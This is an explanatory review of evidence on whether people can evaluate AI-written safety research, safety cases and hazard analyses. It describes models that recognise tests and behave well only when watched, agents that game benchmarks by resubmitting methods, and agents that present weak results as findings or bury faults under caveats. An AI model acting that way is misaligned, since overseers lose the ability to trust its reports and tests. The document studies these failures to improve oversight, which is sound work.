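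Despite this criticism, the human results show that people with little time approve more wrong answers when a model has learned to sound right, though they are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model. In the original experiment, the reward model was not given the story. This is an extreme case of a grader who cannot check the work, and training against it made the model's answers more persuasive but not more accurate. In the repaired experiment, the reward model was given the story, and training made the answers more accurate. Together, the experiments suggest that training for approval does most harm on tasks that people judge badly, so the third premise depends on the second.

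Later work is consistent with this reading but doesn't replace the human study. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on an AI evaluator's approval first became more accurate, then collapsed while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) supports the mechanism in theory by giving conditions that link people's preferences to a model's drift towards uncritical agreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most major RLHF papers don't report how much their raters agreed, so readers can't tell how reliable the approval was. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026), a preregistered study of invented references, still named the work of Wen and colleagues as the closest earlier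 result.

### Unfamiliar mistakes and arguments nobody can follow

Bowkis and colleagues give the file name "scheming_test.py" as their main example of a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. A model that sees the name could work out that it is being tested. The name takes seconds to fix, but a reviewer who knows how people go wrong may not think to look for it. Bowkis and colleagues add that models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could also recognise a test from details that no person would check.

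These are good illustrations, but they do not show that people catch fewer AI errors than human ones. Showing that would require comparing detection rates for errors of similar importance, and Bowkis and colleagues cite no such comparison. A mistake can also be unlike a human one and still be obvious. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied finished hours early with more than half of their model-use budget unspent, although their papers did not meet their own standard for success. Few researchers would do that, and people could notice it without special training.

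The premise that people cannot evaluate some AI arguments is a conjecture about future systems. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that a solution for superhuman AI might depend on concepts people don't have, or on patterns an AI has learned from more data than anyone could read. A reviewer could reject every argument she can't follow, but she would also reject some sound work, and a developer in a hurry may not let her.

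### Ten results with one shared assumption

Suppose the reviewer of the coding agent has ten positive test results. Before seeing them, she thought the agent was equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each test comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the agent is safe and 0.4 if it is unsafe. If the results are independent, each one doubles the odds that the agent is safe. Ten of them raise the odds to 1,024 to 1, so the chance that the agent is unsafe is about 0.1%.

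Now suppose that all ten tests assume the agent cannot tell a test from real work. There is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, in which case every test comes out positive with probability 0.8 whether the agent is safe or not. The probability of ten positives is then:

- from a safe agent, 0.8¹⁰, or about 10.7%
- from an unsafe agent, 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 1.1%

The ten results therefore favour safety by only about 10 to 1, and a 9% chance remains that the agent is unsafe.

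| Positive results | Chance the agent is unsafe if results are independent | Chance it is unsafe if a shared assumption may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

After the first ten results, more of the same kind barely reduce the reviewer's doubt, because nearly all of what remains is about the assumption. If she could reduce the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the original ten results would leave only a 1.1% chance that the agent is unsafe. She would do better to spend a day finding out whether the agent recognises tests than to ask for a thousand more results. She can't tell from the results whether the assumption is false, because an unsafe agent that recognises tests passes them exactly as often as a safe one.

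Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar case, in which ten papers on whether a model is scheming all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Results can also be wrong together because copies of one model share weights and training data, researchers share methods, and reviewers share biases. Some of these links are hard to find by comparing results two at a time. For example, suppose you toss two coins and record the first result, the second result, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. One remedy is to let an agent pick a few key papers, which makes the evidence easier to combine but means trusting the agent's choice. Another is a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which uncertainties depend on which others, but it can include only the connections somebody has thought of.

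The arithmetic is certain, but it is unclear how strongly AI-generated results depend on each other in practice. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) offer some indirect evidence from Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents propose ways to train unwanted behaviour out of other models. The same basic approach was used in 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy (here, a model's habit of giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and 95% of those for reducing power-seeking. The agents worked from a shared literature survey and could see each other's results, so the similarity may not be due to their shared weights. But a reviewer who counted each method as a separate discovery would have counted much the same idea many times.

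### When a benchmark decides

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also partly answer the argument. They say the work they automated is comparatively safe to hand over because an objective benchmark measures whether a method works, so flawed human judgement is less likely to let errors through. They studied ten failures, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and false claims about a source. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received scores on several benchmarks.

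A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. If training raised a model's result from 0.5 to 0.8 out of 1, the method had closed 60% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any benchmark result fails to improve. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (earning a good score without doing what the score is meant to measure). For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

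The team compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers addressed, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents because only they could revise their methods after seeing the scores. Each agent result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat.

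A benchmark can show whether a score went up, but people still have to decide whether the score measures the right thing. Chen, Wen and Kirchner read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before including it. They also had to decide what counted as preserving a model's other abilities, and they rejected a method only if a score on mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, yet all ten made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The team explains that the rule excludes a collapse in abilities but does not certify that they are unchanged. One version of the paper summarises the outcome as "preserving general capability" and the other as "largely preserving" it, so a reviewer who read only the summary could get a different impression depending on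 the version.

Language models also graded several of the benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and scored the behavioural audits that served as a further test. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, mostly agents that resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. A monitor built on the same model as the agents could miss kinds of cheating that the model does not recognise as cheating. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* that agents that control both a result and the evidence for it cheat far more often on open-ended research than on narrowly specified tasks.

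In the experiment closest to one model helping to assess the next, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But the behavioural audit was both the target of the training and the measure of its success, so it could not be an independent check. Chen, Wen and Kirchner caution that the finding covers only the ten failures they measured and does not directly apply to overall alignment. They also acknowledge that their results may not carry over to hard-to-supervise research, and that agents have nothing to aim at when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Their study therefore narrows the argument of Bowkis and colleagues but does not refute it. Reviewers have less to judge where a good benchmark exists, but someone still has to decide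 whether the benchmarks together justify the claim that a system is safe.

### Research that is easier and harder to evaluate

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. "Number go up" research, where a clear metric measures success, is the easiest to evaluate, and most of the Anthropic experiment was of this kind. Ordinary empirical science is harder because people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test an interpretation by running more experiments. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, is the hardest because people can do little except think and argue about it, and disagreements often persist.

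Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical safety research, because he thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science. He also expects strong commercial incentives to solve the same evaluation problems in fields such as biology. Automated empirical research could then test ways of evaluating conceptual safety research. He focuses on AI systems about as good as the best human researchers, so his case does not require people to evaluate arguments far beyond their own abilities.

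A safety case falls only partly into the easier category. Carlsmith calls it at least partly a conceptual project, since someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that a safety case for the first human-level AI researchers will not need major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful, partly because they think that even the empirical work involves small judgement calls throughout. They and Carlsmith disagree largely about whether further experiments would expose a bad judgement before anyone acts on it. Experiments might do so for the coding agent, whose failures are frequent enough to count and mild enough to survive. It is much less clear that they would for a failure that appears only when a system is powerful enough to do serious damage.

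Carlsmith also separates judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A researcher who reads a colleague's report usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer. Evidence that an AI system was trying to do so is harder to get, so the same amount of checking may justify less confidence in an AI-written report than in a human-written one.

### Research that its expert readers rejected

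Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could handle research that has no clear metric. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and further money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but neither paper came close to acceptance. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and the reviewers rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5.

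The agents proposed ideas much like those of the original authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach. They also asked AI reviewers for comments over dozens of rounds. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Readers of a safety report could mistake these caveats for caution even though the underlying faults remain.

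These results count against the strongest version of the worry, at least for now, because the agents' flawed research did not fool expert readers. A second run on one of the questions, with a different model and software, had much the same result. But the study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

The reviewers of the agents' papers were also about as well prepared as reviewers can be, since they had spent months answering the same questions. A reviewer with two days to read a 60-page draft lacks that preparation. Kirgis and colleagues did not give the papers to less prepared readers, so nobody knows how many would have accepted them.

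## How people judge safety arguments and hazard analyses

Engineers have rarely tested how well they review safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who are safety researchers, point out that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they work or are worth the money. They dismiss some common objections to safety cases but find others credible, including the risk of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The format may encourage this bias because someone writing a safety case usually starts from the conclusion that the system is safe and then collects support for it.

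### Diagrams, text and doubt

Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. His own experiment tested whether the notation people use to write a safety argument influences how they structure it. Reviewers receive an argument that someone else has already structured, so even a large effect on writers would not show which notation helps reviewers find flaws.

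The software company BlackBerry QNX presents its safety arguments in different notations for different readers. According to its *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, outside auditors expect Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram that links claims to the arguments and evidence beneath them. To convince its own safety engineers, the company also prepares a Bayesian belief network, which lets them express doubt and give some parts of the argument more weight than others. For example, everyone may agree that a team was trained while the quality of the training remains in doubt. This account comes from the company itself, which did not test whether its engineers find more flaws with the network.

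Diagrams can make people's judgements of arguments more consistent. In *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022) asked 98 master's students with no training in argumentation to rate the strength of short everyday arguments. In one example, a train will be on time according to the company's website but 20 minutes late according to its app. Hackers have recently corrupted the company's data, and its share price has fallen. The hacking is a reason to doubt both the website and the app, but the fall in share price is not. All the students read the arguments as text, and 57 also saw a diagram of which arguments attacked which.

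The team then checked the ratings against principles from formal theories of argument. One principle is that an argument's strength should depend only on the pattern of attacks, whatever the subject. Students with diagrams followed this principle more often than students with only text on all five pairs of tasks that compared different subjects. On the pair with the largest gap, the rates were 65% with diagrams and 7% with only text.

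That principle is a poor standard for a safety reviewer, however, because two test results can occupy the same place in a diagram and differ greatly in quality. The students also saw diagrams that the researchers had drawn, which revealed part of the answer. A safety reviewer gets her diagram from the people whose argument she is checking, and if they have linked a claim to irrelevant evidence, that link will look the same as a valid one.

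### What two reviewers found in real safety cases

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, found many such links. Two members of the team separately read three real safety cases, or the main diagrams from them, and marked every passage whose reasoning seemed faulty. They then met to agree which of these passages contained fallacies. The first case supported a plan to fly aircraft closer together vertically over Europe, the second was for a radioactive waste store in Swiss clay, and the third was a preliminary case for European airspace as a whole.

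| Safety case | Fallacies found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Found by both | Different fallacies in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Waste store | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

In the aircraft case, one claim in the argument was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid. Three of the four supporting premises were only that somebody had specified various aspects of the training, which could be true even if the training was bad.

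The overlap in that case is small partly because the argument repeated one faulty inference many times and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. But even if that type of fallacy is excluded, A found ten fallacies and B found three, with none in common. Both reviewers complained twice of ambiguous language, but about different passages.

The airspace case allows a rough estimate of how many fallacies both reviewers missed. A found ten fallacies, including four of the eight that B found. If A found half of all the fallacies in the document, there were about 20. The two reviewers together found 14, so both missed about six. This estimate assumes that every fallacy was equally easy to find. Both reviewers probably noticed the obvious ones, so the true total is probably higher, but the counts are too small to estimate by how much.

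The reviewers knew they were looking for fallacies, which should have helped them, but they were not experts in air traffic or nuclear waste. They had no answer key and decided between themselves what counted as a fallacy, so the study cannot show how often they objected to sound reasoning. They planned a controlled trial to test whether the team's list of 33 common fallacies made students and engineers more accurate at finding fallacies in a set of safety arguments.

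Greenwell and colleagues left emotional appeals and deliberate deception out of that list because they assumed that safety arguments don't contain them. They also dropped the fallacy of "style over substance". These omissions were reasonable for documents written by engineers in 2006. They are less reasonable for text written by a model, because training can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate, as it did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

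### How experts rate AI-generated hazard analyses

Researchers have asked experts to rate hazard analyses by AI systems more often than whole safety cases. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects several of the results. Diemert and Weber (2023) found that 64% of a model's responses contained useful information. Qi and colleagues tried four models on HAZOP, a method in which engineers ask how each part of an industrial process could depart from its intended operation. Between 19% and 37% of the resulting scenarios were "semantically valid". Charalampidou and colleagues used GPT-4, a 2023 model, for part of STPA, a method for finding commands that would be unsafe in some situation, for instance because they come too late. An expert needed to correct about half of the unsafe commands that GPT-4 listed.

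These percentages can't be used to rank the models, because "useful", "valid" and "needs correction" are different standards. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises the Diemert and Weber study as finding that less than half of the output was correct. That can be true even if 64% of the responses were useful. Suppose an AI-written hazard analysis warns that the coding agent could delete the company's backups, when the agent has no access to them. The warning is incorrect, but it is useful if it leads the reviewer to check the agent's access rights. A reviewer who wants evidence can tolerate far fewer such errors than an engineer who wants ideas.

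A valid scenario can be too trivial to matter. An entry that needs correction might have one clumsy word, or it might describe a hazard that doesn't exist.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues state their standard more explicitly. They gave GPT-4o a diagram of a system and its known hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe commands or accident scenarios at a time. An engineer then dismissed the incorrect ones, which the team defined as those that were hallucinated or unrelated to the system or its environment. They report high accuracy, but by this definition an entry can pass because it is relevant, even if a more serious hazard should have been listed instead. The test system also came from the official STPA handbook, which may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

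All these figures describe models that are now well behind the best available. Current models probably do better, so the reviewer of the coding agent should not treat 50% as the error rate of her draft. But even with a better model, it would still be hard to decide what a correct analysis is. Siddique gives the example of a robot that moves its arm unexpectedly. The hazard is minor in a supervised factory cell, serious in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of someone with dementia who may not understand a warning. An expert who doesn't know where the robot will work cannot tell whether the hazard's severity is rated correctly.

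The ratings also cover only the entries that a model produced. An analysis may contain only valid entries and still omit the worst hazard, and reading it may make the omission harder for a reviewer to notice.

### Doubts that experts rate differently

AI systems can also look for defeaters in a safety case that people have written. Viger, Murphy and colleagues tested this in 2024 on two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. The AI produced 171 defeaters with few significant hallucinations. The developers of the two safety cases confirmed 25% of the defeaters as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument.

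The other 75% were not necessarily wrong. A developer might reject a doubt because the case already deals with it, or because he wrote the argument and believes it. Somebody still has to read all 171 defeaters, which at five minutes each would take more than 14 of the 16 hours in the two-day review.

Two safety experts also scored three parts of each defeater: what was wrong, where in the argument the problem lay, and why it was a problem. They gave each part 0 if it was missing or unacceptable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. One defeater was that the collider depended entirely on a single system to detect dangerous losses from its particle beam. It scored 2 for what and where, but 1 for why, because its only reason was that the detection system might fail.

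Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, calculated how far the two experts agreed. They used Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement between two raters with the agreement one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

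| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | Collider |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where the problem lies | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it is a problem | −0.02 | 0.15 |

For the cruise control, the experts gave the same "why" score to 42 of 75 defeaters (56%). Chance alone would have produced 57% agreement, given how often each expert used each score, so kappa is (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about −0.02.

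The low kappa makes the experts' disagreement look worse than it was. Both gave most of these defeaters a 2, so they would often have agreed by chance, which tends to keep kappa low. Nearly all their disagreements were between 1 and 2, so they mostly disagreed about whether a reason was specific enough, and seldom about whether there was an acceptable reason at all. Even so, they differed on 44% of the reasons, and reviewers need the reason to decide whether a doubt matters.

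Rohlinger and colleagues propose training an automated rater on the defeaters that the experts scored alike. This may make ratings more consistent, but it cannot show which expert was right where they disagreed.

### Why matching an expert's answer is not enough

Many studies compare a model's answer with one that a person has already written. *CoDefeater* (2024) compared a language model's defeaters with a list written by people. Human assessors rated each one as a complete match, a partial match or no match, and the model completely identified more than half of the defeaters on the list.

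A match shows that a model can reproduce an expert's answer, but the expert may be wrong. A model that perfectly copied the aircraft separation case would have copied all 29 fallacies. A model would also get no credit for finding real flaws that the experts overlooked, because those flaws would not be on the experts' list. Reviewers need to know whether a model can find problems that the people involved have missed, and comparing its answers with theirs cannot measure that.

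*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) is the most thorough criticism of this research. Graydon and Lehman, of NASA's Langley Research Center, surveyed 14 works that proposed using language models to write, challenge or formalise assurance arguments. Only eight described a study of how well this worked. Four works tested a model's knowledge of the notation, for example by asking how many elements a goal structure has, although manuals with the answers are available online. Six tested whether a model could replicate arguments or defeaters that people had written.

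Graydon and Lehman have two main objections to the replication tests. The examples came from papers older than the models' training cut-off, so a model might have been repeating its training data. The examples were also small and academic, and left out much of what the standards for real aircraft require. They conclude that there is no evidence of an ability that extends to full safety arguments in any field. They add that some published "defeaters" are ordinary failures, such as a loss of power, which a hazard analysis should already include. It is therefore unclear how much a separate search for defeaters adds.

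Their criticism shows that the tests were weak, but not whether the models could do the work. Later studies answer only part of that criticism. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang wrote a safety case for part of an open-source self-driving system and then had a language model re-create it. Because the case was new, the model was unlikely to have seen it. But the team gave the model the documents they had produced while writing the case, including their hazard analysis, so people had already done much of the thinking. The standard was again a human answer, this time written by researchers who had not built the system.

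Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, compared human-written safety cases and similar arguments with versions written by GPT-4o. In the two collections they used, GPT-4o's versions contained counterparts for 75% and 99% of the elements in the human versions, such as claims and pieces of evidence. The links between those elements matched much less well, scoring 0.50 and 0.18, where 1 is a perfect match. Different links aren't always worse, since Siddique expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine) for the same system. But the links show which evidence supports which claim, so a reviewer who checks only that the expected topics are present would miss this difference.

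A classifier could tell the human-written cases from GPT-4o's with an F1 score of about 0.94, where 1 would mean no errors. Only 46 of the cases were human-written, and 39 of those came from a single drone dataset in a format that none of the AI cases used, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the format as well as the author. No people took part in this test, so it doesn't show whether reviewers could tell the two kinds of case apart or would judge them differently.

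### The missing experiment

Graydon and Lehman point out that supervising an AI system's work differs from writing an argument oneself, and that nobody knows how well people do this supervision. They worry that AI will make the necessary thinking harder to do properly and more tempting to cut short. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) asks whether people produce good safety cases despite the struggle of writing them or because of it. If it is because of the struggle, an AI draft could save time by removing the work that makes a safety case good. Neither presentation offers data on this, and Graydon and Lehman call for experiments.

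A direct test would ask qualified reviewers to judge complete safety cases while researchers varied whether a human or an AI had written them. None of the studies above did this. Viger's experts rated only AI-generated defeaters, the two reviewers on Greenwell's team read only human-written cases, and Ikhwantri and Marijan compared both kinds without human judges.

To know which safety cases were wrong, the researchers could train two versions of the coding agent. One would almost never alter files outside its task. The other would behave well whenever it recognised a test, but would alter such files about once in 200 tasks in real work. Both would pass the same 2,000 tests, so the claim of fewer than one violation in 500 tasks would look equally well supported for both, although it would be true only for the first. The supporting files for the second agent would contain a clue, such as a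 file name that revealed the test. Safety engineers and a current AI system would then each write a safety case for both agents from the same evidence. The researchers would repeat this with other pairs of agents to make sure that the results did not depend on one kind of fault.

The researchers would randomly assign each case a source label, so that half of the AI-written cases were labelled as human-written and half of the human-written ones as AI-written. They could then measure the effect of the writing by comparing how reviewers judged human and AI text under the same label, and the effect of the label by comparing how they judged the same text under different labels. The researchers would have to tell the reviewers about the false labels afterwards.

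Reviewers would accept or reject each case and give their main reason. The shares of sound and flawed cases they accepted would show how well they distinguished the two and how readily they accepted cases overall. Their reasons would show whether they rejected flawed cases for their actual flaws. Asking which case they preferred would be less informative. In one of his slides, Bloomfield asks why he preferred the "worse" safety report.

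The main obstacle is the amount of expert time required. Suppose reviewers reject 60% of flawed cases written by people but only 45% of flawed cases written by AI. Researchers would need about 170 independent reviews of flawed cases for each kind of author to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At two days per review, that is 680 working days, not counting reviews of sound cases. Short extracts with planted errors would take much less time to review, and Greenwell and colleagues planned something similar for human-written arguments. But reviewers would not have to work through a long document, and planted errors may be easier to recognise than the ones AI systems make.

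## Anchoring on an AI draft and missing what it leaves out

People reviewing an AI draft can make an error of commission, by accepting a false statement, or an error of omission, by failing to notice a hazard the draft never mentions.

Suppose the 60-page draft in the two-day review lists twelve hazards of letting the coding agent work on the company's code. One is that the agent could delete a shared library. The draft lists a daily backup as the safeguard, but the backup runs once a week. If the reviewer accepts this entry, she makes an error of commission, which she could have avoided by looking up the backup schedule. The draft also omits the hazard that the agent could paste company code into an outside website while looking for help with a bug. If she overlooks that hazard, she makes an error of omission.

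She could check every line of the draft and correct the backup entry without learning about the leak, because no line is about it. The draft may include a claim that its twelve hazards are the only serious ones, but she can't test that claim by checking those twelve. She needs something to compare the draft with, such as a list of the agent's permissions. If the list includes internet access, she can ask what could go wrong with that access and find the leak herself.

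### How people read an incomplete list

In the psychology study *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people different versions of a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. People were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". Adding detail to the diagram had little effect, but splitting one branch into two made that cause seem more important. Similarly, an AI draft that splits file damage into five entries instead of one might make it seem a bigger part of the risk.

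Suppose a fault tree for a car attributes 30% of failures to dead batteries. If someone removes the battery branch, the branch for "all other" problems should grow by 30 percentage points. Russo and Kolzow (1994) explain in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* that people move only part of the missing probability to that branch, partly because causes they can't see come to mind less easily. Estimating likelihoods for a familiar machine is different from searching for hazards in a new AI system. But a reviewer who knows less about the AI system than most people know about cars can recall fewer of the missing causes.

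### The competence shadow

Siddique calls this narrowing of a reviewer's thinking the "competence shadow" and proposes a mathematical model of it. Anchoring, the pull of a first answer on later judgement, is one part of the model. Four mechanisms reduce the reviewer's ability to find hazards that the AI missed:

| Mechanism | What happens to the reviewer | Share of her ability that remains |
|---|---|---|
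| Framing | She thinks mainly of the kinds of hazard in the draft | 0.8 |
| Attention | She spends most of her effort checking the listed hazards | 0.3 |
| Confidence | She drops some of her own ideas because the AI didn't list them | 0.7 |
| Time | Managers shorten her schedule because the draft took minutes | 0.6 |

Attention has the largest effect in this example. A reviewer can finish checking twelve entries and see progress along the way, but a search for unlisted hazards has no obvious end and may find nothing.

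Siddique multiplies the four shares. For one reviewer who reads the AI's analysis first, the formula is:

share of hazards found = a + (1 − a) × s × h

Here a is the share of hazards the AI finds, h is the share the reviewer would find alone, and s is the product of the four values in the table. The formula assumes she keeps every real hazard in the AI's list. It covers only errors of omission, not false entries she accepts.

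In Siddique's example, the AI finds 65% of hazards and a person working alone finds 85%. The product s is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.10. Out of 100 hazards, the AI lists 65. The reviewer would normally find about 30 of the other 35, but after reading the draft she finds only three. Together they find 68, 17 fewer than she would have found alone.

The result depends on how the person and the AI divide the work. Siddique compares four arrangements:

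| Arrangement | Division of work | Mechanisms that remain | Predicted share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | The AI analyses the system, then the person reviews its analysis | All four | 68% |
| Independent analysis | Both analyse the system separately, then a lead analyst combines the results | Time | 84% with one person, 88% with three |
| Tool augmentation | The person does the analysis and the AI does tasks such as formatting | None, if the AI does only those tasks | 84% |
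| Human-initiated exploration | The person analyses the system first, then the AI looks for gaps | Confidence and time | 90% |

Siddique's published comparison uses one person for serial dependency (68%) and three for independent analysis (88%). With three people in each, the formulas give 73% and 88%, so independent analysis still does much better.

The 84% for independent analysis with one person is below the 85% for a person alone, which can't be right because adding a second list can't remove hazards from the first. The formula for independent analysis includes a 12% chance that a hazard falls into a blind spot shared by the people and the AI, but Siddique leaves this chance out of the figure for a person alone and the formula for serial dependency. If all three include it, a person alone finds about 78% of hazards, serial dependency finds 66%, and independent analysis finds 84%.

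Siddique also makes a mistake in the condition for using serial dependency safely, writing that it does no harm if the AI finds at least 74% of hazards. With the same values, the formula gives 84%. An organisation that relied on the published number could adopt serial dependency with an AI that still made its reviews worse.

### How much depends on the estimates

Siddique calls the values illustrative and acknowledges that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. One of them is the estimate that engineers spend 60 to 70% of their effort checking the AI's output. The research cited for it supports the claim that people tend to monitor automated output at the expense of independent analysis, but the percentage is Siddique's own.

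The model also assumes that people who put in 30% of the effort of a full search find 30% as many missing hazards. This is probably too pessimistic, because people tend to find the obvious hazards first. If they found 60% as many, the predicted total would rise from 68% to 71%.

Multiplying the four values also assumes that the mechanisms are independent. Framing and attention may partly be the same effect, since someone who spends the day checking entries about file damage will keep thinking about file damage. If the four mechanisms overlapped completely, only the strongest would count and the total would be 74%. They could also make one another worse. Siddique argues that a shorter schedule strengthens the other three, but the formula doesn't include this.

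These changes don't reverse the prediction that reading the draft first does harm. After reading it, the reviewer would have to find at least 20 of the 35 hazards the AI missed to match the 85 she would find alone. So the prediction depends on whether reading the draft cuts the number she finds among those 35 from 30 to fewer than 20. It also depends on how good the AI is, because a better one leaves fewer hazards for her to miss.

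Siddique proposes an experiment in which safety engineers carry out hazard analyses under each arrangement while researchers record how they divide their effort, which of their own findings they keep and how many new hazards they find. The researchers could choose systems whose hazards are known from later incidents, and give some engineers a draft that omits several of those hazards. Comparing them with engineers who had no draft would show how many of the omitted hazards the draft caused people to miss.

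To separate the mechanisms, the engineers could write down every hazard they thought of, including those they later dropped. If they thought of the leak but left it out of the final analysis, framing was not the problem. Some engineers could also have a fixed search period in which they could not check the draft. That would remove most of the attention effect and leave framing. Finally, the researchers could give half of each group less time. Suppose that with enough time, engineers find 80% of the omitted hazards without a draft and 20% with one, and that less time reduces the first figure to 48%. If the effects of the draft and the shorter time multiply, the second figure should fall to 12%.

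### Do earlier comments direct attention?

Experiments on code review give some evidence about parts of the model. In *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020), 85 developers each reviewed one of two code changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of which were of the same kind. About half of the developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of those two. The researchers then counted how many developers found the remaining two bugs.

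| Kind of bug in the comment | Bug still to find | Found by those who saw the comment | Found by those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check for an empty input, which reviewers rarely look for | Same kind | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| | Different kind | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Mistake in an unusual case, which reviewers often look for | Same kind | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
| | Different kind | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

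Only the first difference was statistically significant. The comment reminded developers of a kind of bug they would usually have ignored, and there was no clear evidence that it distracted them from other bugs. Spadini and colleagues had expected the comment to distract developers, and about 70% of them had seemed prone to this sort of bias in a separate word test.

However, the groups were too small to rule out a loss. In both code changes, people who saw the comment found the different kind of bug somewhat less often, and for the first change the data are compatible with anything from a large loss to a gain. The developers also saw just one comment, written by a person, which gave them little to check and no reason to think the review was complete. A 60-page draft may affect people differently. If it mentions one way that code could leak, the reviewer may well look for others, but this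 experiment gives no reason to expect that twelve entries about file damage would remind her of leaks.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to a full draft in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted 48 issues in short programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The developers worked alone in a third of the reviews and started from a review by GPT-4 in another third. The AI reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, but the final reviews contained a median of 50% whether or not people had started from an AI review.

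If the developers had kept every planted issue that the AI caught and found the others as often as people working alone, they would have found about 71% in total. They seem to have found only about 14% of the planted issues that the AI missed, a little over a quarter of the rate for people working alone. This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median, and because the AI may have missed the harder issues. With Siddique's values for the four mechanisms, the model predicts a total of 45%, so the draft did less harm here than predicted.

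Developers who started from an AI review still added almost five issues of their own per review on average, though few of these were among the planted ones. They tended to stay near the lines the AI had flagged. Reviews written without help covered 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those that began with an AI review. The AI reviews did not save time or make developers more confident.

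GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably find more of the planted issues, but *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites the experiment as a caution against trusting AI reviews too much. Developers may still want to start from an AI review. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, described in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), they generally preferred a tool that showed the AI's review at the start to one that waited for their questions. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was, and it doesn't show which tool helped them find more bugs.

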